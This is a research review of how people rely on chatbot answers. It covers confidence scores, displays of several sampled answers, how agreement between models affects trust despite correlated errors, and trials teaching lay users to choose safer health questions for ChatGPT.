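Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

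In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues calculated this error for models' confidence in their answers and for people's confidence in the same answers. People's error was much larger, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues report that wording the explanations to match a model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

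This kind of signal can help people tell right answers from wrong ones without checking them, because doubtful wording appears more often on wrong answers. But the finding is about how confident people felt, not whether they acted on the answers. Current chatbots' wording also doesn't necessarily follow this pattern. Kim and colleagues cite work by Mielke and colleagues, which found that how confident or doubtful models' wording sounded was a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

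### When the signal is misleading

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help users identify wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers. Another model might report 99% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one. It is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but a user who knew to reject any answer scored below 95% would reject all the wrong ones. Most users don't know what cutoff to use and would take a score of 90% as a reason to accept the answer.

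Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested confidence signals deliberately left uncalibrated to reflect what current systems might show. They gave 192 US adults eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and a second saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a percentage on each. A fourth saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had assigned lower probabilities.

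| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Diagram of claims | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.70 |

None of the displays detectably changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones or how many questions they got right. The shaded words made people more willing to accept answers overall (73% compared with 67%). Perhaps people took the lack of shading on other words as a sign of high model confidence.

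People who saw the diagram opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and ran a web search for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside sources. This didn't make them less accurate, probably because these questions were hard to check. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got half of them wrong. A display that discouraged searching could do more harm on questions that a search could settle.

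All the participants had used a chatbot before, and the researchers had aimed to recruit people with a degree. Many participants said they already knew AI could be wrong, so the displays may have taught them less than they would teach other users.

In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, highlighting improbable words had the opposite effect on the logic questions. People switched less often to both right and wrong advice, and d′ rose only from 0.26 to 0.36. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the task and whether people had to answer first. But both displays relied on the probability of each word, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may split the probability between "doctor" and "physician" in a correct sentence, and assign a high probability to every word of a common misconception.

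Even an informative signal can increase overreliance. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and users accept 720 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. The company then adds a confidence score, which is low for 30 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Users reject every answer with a low score but are reassured by high scores and accept 90% of the rest. They now accept 783 right answers instead of 720, but also 63 wrong ones instead of 60. That trade-off is good for trivia but may not be for questions about medicines, because the wrong answers users still accept all have high scores, which encourage users to trust them.

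More accurate confidence scores would reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues describe a music recommendation experiment by Radensky and colleagues in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, although people could still reject good suggestions. A score based on agreement between samples would be harder to make accurate, because it would still be high when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

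## What do people do when shown several answers to the same question?

A multiple-sample display shows users several of a model's answers to the same question, rather than a confidence score that reduces the variation between them to one number. Users have to notice for themselves whether the answers agree. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested such a display on 252 people in the US and the UK.

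### One, two or three passages

All participants first said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer is the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. Participants then read one, two or three short passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo, and they could not look anything up.

The researchers asked ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5, the question repeatedly until they had one passage that named the UK and one that named Germany. They edited the two to match in structure and used ChatGPT to paraphrase them, which gave them enough passages for every possible mixture and order of right and wrong answers. There were 14 arrangements, with 18 people in each.

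After reading, people answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity. Conflict between passages lowered the rating by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23) and raised comprehension by an estimated 0.13. The comprehension gain held for people who read two passages, but there was no significant effect for people who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that two conflicting passages make people read more closely, while three are too much to take in. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information I was seeing".

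The evidence that conflicting passages improve comprehension is weaker than it sounds. Average scores were about the same whether or not the passages conflicted, and the gain appears only after adjusting for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. In this experiment, passages conflicted unless that share was 0% or 100%, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share.

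The scoring may also explain part of the gain. Someone who read two passages naming Germany was marked wrong on the main question even if they understood both perfectly, while anyone who saw a conflict had at least one correct passage on the screen. The fairest test of close reading was a question about a detail that was the same in every passage, and conflict had no significant effect on the answers to it.

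### Did people reject wrong answers in particular?

Lee and colleagues also report switch fractions, or how often people changed their answer after seeing the AI's. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the AI's. When a set of three answers conflicted, the researchers counted the majority answer as the AI's.

| Passages shown | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
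|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three, all in agreement | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When people saw no conflict, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer, compared with 38 of 54 when the passages were split. The switching rate fell by about the same amount whether the majority was right (from 95% to 71%) or wrong (from 95% to 69%). Discernment (d′) was therefore close to zero with or without a conflict, while caution (c) rose from −1.6 to −0.5. These figures suggest that conflict made people more cautious but no better at recognizing a wrong majority.

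This is what we would expect if people had little basis for choosing. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already thought. Choosing the passage that matches one's first answer helps only if that answer was right, so it would mislead someone who began with Germany rather than the UK.

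The numbers are too small to show whether the display reduced acceptance more for wrong majorities or for right ones. Acceptance fell by 2 points more for wrong majorities, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 27 points less to 32 points more. The two columns also describe different kinds of people, since everyone in the first had begun with a wrong answer and everyone in the second had begun with the right one, in some cases probably because they knew it.

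Another limit is that the results come from a single question. Germany is a plausible answer, so readers could not easily rule it out. People might do much better if one of two conflicting answers were absurd. The table also has no result for two conflicting passages, because a tie has no majority and Lee and colleagues did not calculate a switch fraction for it. Yet they recommend showing two passages when a model is less accurate.

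### Where the caution falls

Showing several answers can still be useful even though conflicting answers reduce reliance on the majority answer equally whether it is right or wrong. A chatbot's answers conflict more often on questions it tends to get wrong, so the display should reduce reliance more often on those questions.

The model described earlier always gets 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 100. With three samples for each question, the majority is right on 900 questions and wrong on 100. The samples conflict on 75 questions, and the majority is right on half of those. This means the samples conflict for only 4% of the right majorities but 38% of the wrong ones. If people accept the majority answer for 95% of unanimous sets and 70% of split ones, roughly as in the experiment, their acceptance of wrong answers is 9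 points lower than if they accepted 95% of everything, and their acceptance of right answers is 1 point lower. Their d′ rises from 0 to about 0.5, although they still can't tell which split majorities are wrong.

Whether this improves accuracy depends on what people do next. They newly reject about 19 answers, half of which are right. If they then guess between yes and no, the gains and losses cancel out. If they look up all 19 in a reliable source, which the experiment didn't let them do, they correct about nine errors and lose no right answers.

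The calculation also assumes that people remain just as willing to accept unanimous answers after seeing contradictions. If their acceptance of unanimous answers fell by 5 percentage points, they would reject another 43 right answers and only three wrong ones. If they guessed after each rejection, accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points. Such a drop in acceptance is plausible, given the lower ratings of the AI's capacity. Lee and colleagues could not observe it because each person answered only one question.

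They estimated how the displays would perform with more or less accurate models by resampling their data. Two passages seemed to help comprehension at every accuracy from 50% to 98%, and three seemed to hurt it. The benefit of two passages grew as accuracy rose. A model that is nearly always right rarely gives conflicting answers, so conflict can't explain that benefit. It may come from reading the same right answer twice, or from chance differences between small groups.

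Lee and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to show one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. Under that rule, users of the best current models would often see only one answer. They would have less to read but would miss the few errors that a second answer could expose.

### Ten answers at once

Ten answers expose far more of the errors that vary between answers than two or three do, if people read them. Swoopes and colleagues gave each of their 19 participants one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, which girl in the family puzzle has an older brother, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. Each person saw their question with one answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which colours marked similar passages. Participants' ratings of trust, workload and how human the AI seemed did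 not differ significantly between the three displays.

The study could easily have missed a real effect. Only four or five people got each question, nearly all the participants were graduate students, and many studied computer science. Half of them saw the ten-answer displays first, so they already knew that the answers varied when they later saw a single answer. The questionnaires measured trust, not whether people adopted wrong answers. Reif and colleagues cite the study as showing that a single response fosters undue trust, which is more than its results support.

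The interviews are more informative because they show people drawing opposite conclusions from variation. One participant, who had the family puzzle, took several different answers to mean that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had read ten accounts of the lightbulb, thought the variety showed that the model was knowledgeable and was offering more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not". A third, who had asked about work-life balance, trusted several answers more than one because "I can always find some information that I really approve of".

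The last comment describes a real risk, since someone who wants a particular answer is more likely to find it among ten. But variety can be harmless, as when ten replies recommend different hobbies or habits and all give good advice. If two replies name different inventors, they can't both be entirely right. A display that shows only that answers vary leaves people to work out whether the differences mean that some answers are wrong.

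Most differences between AI answers to the same question are probably harmless. Before their experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses to 20 questions that people often get wrong. They sorted the differences into five types, ranging from a different main answer to a paraphrase, and paraphrases were the most common. People who routinely saw several answers would therefore spend much of their time on differences that don't matter.

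Seeing conflicting answers also does not teach people that answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants thought the AI had retrieved the wrong information or had been confused by conflicting sources.

### Errors in image descriptions

A study of image descriptions provides the best sign that several answers can improve discernment. Chen, Iyer and Pavel asked 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used screen readers to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine images. Participants got one description for three of the images and a list of nine descriptions for another three. For the other three, they got a single description merged from nine such descriptions, which listed the variants ("marble or glass or wood"), and a summary of where the descriptions agreed and disagreed. The nine descriptions came from three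 models, each asked three times, so the study did not test random variation within one model alone.

The table counts reports of claims that were wrong or that nobody could verify from the image. It leaves out matters of opinion and irrelevant comments.

| Display | Justified reports | False alarms | Share justified | Rated reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 18 | 5 | 78% | 5.8 |
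| List of nine | 69 | 17 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Merged description and summary | 91 | 13 | 88% | 3.9 |

People reported four to five times as many faulty claims when they saw variations, and the share of their reports that were justified did not fall. If they had only become more suspicious, a larger share of their reports would probably have been false alarms.

However, nine descriptions contain more claims than one description does, so there are more errors to find. Chen, Iyer and Pavel did not count the errors that people missed or the correct claims that they left alone, so nobody can calculate d′ from the results. They also picked difficult images and gave people up to four minutes to look for mistakes. Someone who wants to know what is on a restaurant menu will rarely search that hard.

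When people had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on inconsistency, which was the reason for 97 of the 101 reports made with the list. When they had a single description, they mostly objected to missing detail, which is a poor guide to error. One participant judged a description of a bar graph very reliable because it contained no hedges, although descriptions of that image had some of the most factual errors.

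Inconsistency between answers can also lead people to doubt correct claims. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it. When a detail appears in only one of several long answers, it may be invented, or the other answers may have left it out.

Another participant gave an example of a disagreement that was useful because it identified a claim worth checking. One model called a medicine bottle square and another called it round, and he pointed out that he could tell which was right by holding it.

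### Contradictions within one answer

A single answer can also contradict itself, which gives the reader different evidence from two samples that disagree. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested this along with two other features, explanations and links to sources. In the experiment, 308 US adults answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply from the fictional assistant Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each reply included an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last two columns of the table give d′ and c, calculated from the published rates.

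| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ result from the choice of questions. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

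Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When there was no explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a statistically significant difference. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

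The contradictions arose by accident, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. People agreed with the answers with contradictions 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers. The three questions with contradictions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Chen, Kim and colleagues used the same task in the experiment where they found that viewers of a "machine" video were warier of contradictions, but they deliberately put contradictions in right answers too.

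Another reason not to treat the 14-point drop as a forecast of what people do with conflicting samples is that the contradictory explanation revealed the right answer in all three cases. One reply stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A careful reader could correct these mistakes without any other source, but two passages that name the UK and Germany contain no such clue.

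The same researchers also watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT, which could give different replies to the same question. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine. The participants then repeated the questions with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong or telling it to try again. In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer. In the other three they switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, with no clear relation to whether their answers had improved.

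These follow-up prompts were not clean repeats of the original question, and the numbers are very small. But the study shows that a change of answer can prompt a person to investigate. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car appeared in 2008, and later said 2006. The participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions about individual facts.

### Reading load and highlighted differences

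Comparing answers takes time. In the image study, 13 of the 15 participants found that the list of nine descriptions contained too much information. A screen reader reads text in sequence, so participants had to remember earlier descriptions while listening to later ones. Eleven ranked the summary of where the descriptions agreed and disagreed as their favourite display.

Sighted readers have a milder version of the problem. Swoopes and colleagues gave participants four minutes for ten plain answers and two minutes for one, but participants did not report a significantly higher workload with ten. The researchers suspect that some did not engage with the answers thoroughly enough to feel the difference. The coloured highlighting did not detectably reduce the workload, and may have added as much work as it saved.

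One solution is to let software compare the answers. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) built an interface that shows one main answer and checks each of its claims against other samples from the model. Users who doubt a claim can see how consistent it is with those samples and read the passages that support or contradict it. Lee and colleagues propose a simpler design that shows a passage for each of the two most common answers and the share of samples that gave each one. Users would have less to read and could still see whether the split was five to five or nine to one.

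The best display depends on what people need to find out. GROVE, a tool by Reif and colleagues, merges many samples into a branching diagram, in which shared wording forms a common path that splits where the samples differ. Three online experiments compared it with a plain list, using descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram when judging which of two sets of texts was more varied. They were more accurate with the list by 6 points when answering detailed questions about one set, and by 10 points when answering questions about differences between two sets.

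A diagram can therefore make it obvious that answers vary but make the specific differences harder to find. It might help someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot on a subject, but someone comparing two conflicting doses needs the exact words. The experiments can't show whether either display helps people catch errors, because a description of an invented monster has no right answer.

Highlighting can help people find differences without making them much better at dismissing irrelevant ones. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), participants looked for systematic differences between two groups of AI outputs, which they found hard to do by hand. Marking the word patterns that distinguished the groups helped them identify more of the true differences but only slightly reduced the number of false ones they reported. The researchers had not told participants that the marks covered every significant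 difference, so they may have felt obliged to keep looking.

Marking only the claims on which samples disagree would be risky in a tool for catching errors, because an error that appears in every sample would stay unmarked and may look safer as a result. The shaded words in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues may have reassured people in the same way.

Software can avoid this weakness by checking a claim against something other than more samples. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's statements about data to the analysis behind them and highlight any mismatch. When all ten statements were right, people tended to rate them as more accurate with citations than without any explanation. The researchers then planted errors in four statements, for example by having the chatbot misread a correct result, to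 test whether highlighting the mismatch would lower people's ratings of the wrong statements. Accuracy ratings don't show whether people would rely on a statement when making a decision, but this kind of check could expose a misreading even if the chatbot repeated it every time.

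## Does agreement between answers make people trust mistakes?

Showing several answers could backfire when they all make the same mistake, because people may take the agreement as confirmation. In the Nobel laureate experiment by Lee and colleagues, almost everyone abandoned a correct answer whether they read one wrong passage or several that agreed, so the experiment can't show whether repetition makes people easier to mislead. Four studies from 2026 offer better evidence, although none showed people several answers from the same model to the same prompt.

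### How much should matching answers count?

Agreement between advisers is strong evidence that an answer is right when their mistakes are independent. If three such advisers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, all three will be right 72.9% of the time and all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore about 1 in 730.

In the 1,000-question example, each of three samples from the model is also right 90% of the time, but the samples share many mistakes. All three are right on about 862 questions and wrong on about 63, including the 50 stable errors. When all three agree, they are wrong about 1 time in 15. Someone who assumed the samples were independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of almost 50.

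Statisticians can express this overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × φ]

Here *k* is the number of answers and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the answers are always wrong on the same questions. In the example, φ is 0.72, so ten answers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes, and adding more answers can't raise this above 1.4.

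Samples from the same model and prompt share errors because any bias in either affects all of them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the four options in multiple-choice science questions and found that GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in content on only 56% of the questions. Some of the agreement between its samples evidently came from the options' positions in the list, which resending the same prompt would never reveal.

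Different models make more varied mistakes, but their mistakes are still far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

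Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. More accurate models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

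Research on human sources suggests that people don't adjust enough for such overlap. The review *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) reports that people find a claim credible when many channels repeat it, even if they all rely on one source. This happens even when researchers tell people to pay attention to the sources. However, *Here's Your Evidence* (2024) notes that AI fact-checkers were more effective when they cited several primary sources, so people may sometimes consider the number of sources.

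### Panels that agree

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested agreement between AI advisers on 260 people in Japan. Each person judged 50 profiles in one of three tasks, predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. They first answered alone, then read advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again.

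The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots. Decision trees are simple programs that make predictions using a series of yes-or-no tests. All of them were trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on exactly 70% of the profiles but made different predictions for some of them.

The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, or from the majority's advice if the panel was split. RAIR is the rate of switching to right advice, and RSR is the rate of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. Accuracy is the share of these cases where the final answer was right. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

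| Task and advice | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one AI | 54% | 59% | 49% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Income, three agree | 84% | 90% | 21% | 57% | 0.5 |
| Income, split two to one | 44% | 46% | 60% | 51% | 0.2 |
| Reoffending, one AI | 33% | 36% | 73% | 49% | 0.3 |
| Reoffending, three agree | 56% | 54% | 42% | 53% | −0.1 |
| Reoffending, split two to one | 28% | 31% | 75% | 47% | 0.2 |
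| Dating, one AI | 43% | 42% | 56% | 46% | −0.1 |
| Dating, three agree | 63% | 59% | 32% | 57% | −0.2 |
| Dating, split two to one | 35% | 37% | 65% | 48% | 0.1 |

People gave up right answers much more often when three AIs agreed on a wrong one than when a single AI gave it. On the income task, they kept their right answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 49% against a single AI. Across the three tasks, a unanimous panel increased switching to wrong advice by 24 to 31 percentage points over a single AI, and switching to right advice by 17 to 31 points. Discernment (d′) did not change consistently.

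One participant said, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Following the majority was sensible here because unanimous panels were right more often than single trees. Three advisers raised overall accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7% and also helped on the dating task. Five advisers brought no further benefit.

The researchers did not assign agreement at random, so agreement may not explain the whole difference. Three trees agree when a profile clearly favors one answer, and such a profile may also be more likely to change a person's mind. The unanimous rows also come from different profiles and people than the single-AI rows.

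When one of five advisers disagreed with the rest, people were less likely to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks, but this did not protect them from wrong advice in particular. On the reoffending task, people switched to the right answer 68% of the time when all five advisers recommended it, but only 35% of the time when one dissented. They were no more likely to keep their own right answer when one adviser dissented from a wrong majority.

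The trees shared their training data, as samples from one model do. But the researchers had picked them to be diverse, and participants saw them as separate advisers. People might find agreement less convincing if they knew one chatbot had written all three answers. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not detectably change reliance in a further group of 88 people, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on making advisers look human.

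### Agreement that says nothing about accuracy

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* avoids the main ambiguity in the panel study by making agreement uninformative. Its 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car three times, once from photographs, once from technical specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half of the participants also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

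| Separate verdicts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 | −0.43 |
| Agreed and visible | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 | −0.76 |
| Conflicted, but hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Conflicted and visible | 69.4% | 53.3% | 0.42 | −0.30 |

When people could see that the separate verdicts agreed, they accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and got no better at telling the two apart. Seeing the verdicts conflict made almost no difference.

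The researchers also compared the simplest display with the fullest one, which added both the separate verdicts and explanations. With the fullest display, people's acceptance of wrong advice rose by 0.88 percentage points for every one-point rise in their acceptance of right advice. That figure would be 1 if both had risen equally. Accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was right.

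This is the best evidence that agreement itself reassures people, because the researchers chose at random who saw the separate verdicts. Half of those who saw them also read an explanation for each one, but the extra explanations probably don't account for the effect, since the whole group who saw separate verdicts accepted hardly any more advice when the verdicts conflicted. The verdicts came from parts of one system, each working from different information about the car. Repeated samples are even less independent, because they all work from the same prompt. But unlike the matching verdicts in this experiment, matching samples are usually somewhat more likely to be right than a single answer, so people have some reason to be reassured by them.

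The experiment's findings about conflicting answers may carry over less well to chatbots. Participants always had a combined verdict to fall back on, whereas someone who gets two contradictory answers from a chatbot has to choose between them.

### Experts with two AI teammates

People who know a subject well can more easily resist a mistake that several answers share. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, then gave a final answer. The tournament's 16 AI systems used models including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

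Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even when one of the AIs was right. This caution made them miss some right answers, but over the tournament, the share of choices between conflicting AIs that they got right rose from 27% to 75%. They could learn which systems to trust because they found out how each one had performed, and a person comparing samples from one model has no such record.

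When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. This comparison overstates the effect of agreement, because the overall figure includes questions the AIs answered correctly, where they could not have misled anyone. Even so, the teams kept right answers far more often than people in the panel study, probably because the players often knew the answer.

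Teams did worse when an AI agreed with their own mistake. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A person who asks a chatbot the same question several times might likewise keep a mistaken hunch if just one answer matches it.

Gor and colleagues also report that teams were right every time they cited agreement between the AIs as their reason for revising an answer. This can't be true of all revisions, because teams sometimes followed both AIs to a wrong answer. The finding relies on one researcher's interpretation of the match recordings, and the questions on which AIs agree may be easier. The tournament therefore shows how players responded to agreement and disagreement, but not how much either caused them to switch answers.

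### Two answers that may both be wrong

Showing people alternative answers avoids the appearance of agreement, but it can suggest that one of them must be right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. The questions ranged from logic puzzles to spotting deceptive AI assistants, and the researchers used those on which the model was least confident. They counted the model as right on a question if its most common answer across 20 separate samples was correct. Participants did not see these samples.

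| Model's most common answer | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with two suggestions | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The suggestions clearly helped where the model was right, but the gain where it was wrong could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, since its rough 95% interval is −2 to 26 points. Where the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Those who adopted it were right in 22% of cases, compared with 29% for those who rejected it.

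The order of the suggestions also seems to have mattered. On some questions, people failed to use a correct suggestion, often the second of the two, and Xu and colleagues suspect that people fixated on the first. They also found 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and people did worse with the suggestions than without them. Many of these questions were tedious, such as puzzles with long chains of logic, and people may have accepted a suggestion to avoid the work.

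The two suggestions came from one model but were not random samples. The model had to give two different answers, so people saw an alternative even when repeated samples would all have agreed. Ordinary samples would show an alternative less often, especially when the model repeats the same mistake. When two samples do conflict, people would probably still choose from the answers on the screen, because they have the same reason to assume that one is right.

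### When reassurance is costly

Trusting answers because they match can make people more accurate if they would otherwise have guessed, but less accurate if they would otherwise have checked a reliable source. Suppose users of the model in the 1,000-question example see three samples for each question, and agreement changes their behaviour as much as it did in the used-car experiment. They would accept about 79 more right answers and eight more wrong ones. If they would otherwise have rejected those answers and guessed between yes and no, they would be right on about 36 more questions. If they would otherwise have looked the answers up in a reliable source, they would avoid 87 searches but get eight more questions wrong.

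A chatbot could avoid some of this harm by showing a second answer only when it contradicts the first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly suggests showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, although conflict had no effect in that experiment. Users might also learn that a single answer means the samples agreed, and then a single answer would reassure them too.

A direct test would use some questions that a model reliably gets right and some to which it gives the same wrong answer each time. Participants would see either one answer or three matching ones, and some who saw three would also read a warning that the answers came from the same model and could share the same mistake. If the warning lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would have removed the false reassurance of agreement without helping people tell wrong answers from right ones.

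## What has been found for health questions?

Researchers have tested short lessons, disclaimers and highlighted text on people with health questions. None of the health trials described here isolated the effect of learning that a chatbot's answers vary, and none showed people several answers to the same question. The trials do provide evidence on whether lay people choose safer questions, recognise bad advice and follow good advice.

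### Choosing what to ask

An Australian trial taught people to be more careful about which health questions they put to ChatGPT. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) recruited 619 adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education, and analysed 592 after excluding those who failed checks for fraudulent responses.

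The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group watched a 3-minute 40-second animation on what ChatGPT can and can't do. Another viewed seven images with the same messages, including examples of questions to try and to avoid. The control group viewed a government infographic on healthy eating.

Everyone then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT seven kinds of health question, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Four were lower-risk requests for general information, such as "What is gout?" The other three were higher-risk requests for personal advice that would usually need a clinician, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

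| Question for ChatGPT | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about a condition | 4.23 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| Learn about treatments for a condition | 3.94 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Find out what a blood test measures | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Simplify reputable information | 3.63 | 3.53 | 3.60 |
| **Average, lower risk** | **3.94** | **3.90** | **3.89** |
| Get advice about a specific treatment | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
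| Interpret a blood test result | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 |
| Decide whether symptoms need a doctor | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 |
| **Average, higher risk** | **2.42** | **2.69** | **3.12** |

Both lessons lowered people's intention to ask the riskier questions, the animation more so, but neither changed their intention to ask the general ones. The control group preferred general questions by 0.77 points, and the animation roughly doubled that gap to 1.52.

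The lessons also lowered trust. After adjusting for people's earlier ratings, trust averaged 2.58 on a five-point scale after the animation and 2.84 after the images, compared with 3.17 in the control group. This loss of trust didn't put people off asking ChatGPT about health.

Being selective about which questions to ask ChatGPT is different from recognising its wrong answers. Nobody in the trial saw an answer from ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether the lessons affected overreliance or underreliance. Someone might stop asking ChatGPT to interpret a blood test but still believe a false statement about what the test measures. Their lower trust might also make them doubt correct answers to general questions.

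A person who avoids asking AI a health question misses right answers as well as wrong ones, so the benefit depends on whether they ask a doctor instead or guess. Ayre and colleagues did not ask what people would do instead.

The researchers also measured intentions straight after the lesson, and people may not act on those intentions later. The effect on riskier questions did not differ detectably between people with limited and adequate health literacy, but only 103 participants had limited literacy. The lessons may also need frequent updates, because the researchers wrote them between November 2023 and May 2024, and an old list of risky questions could steer people away from questions that current models answer well.

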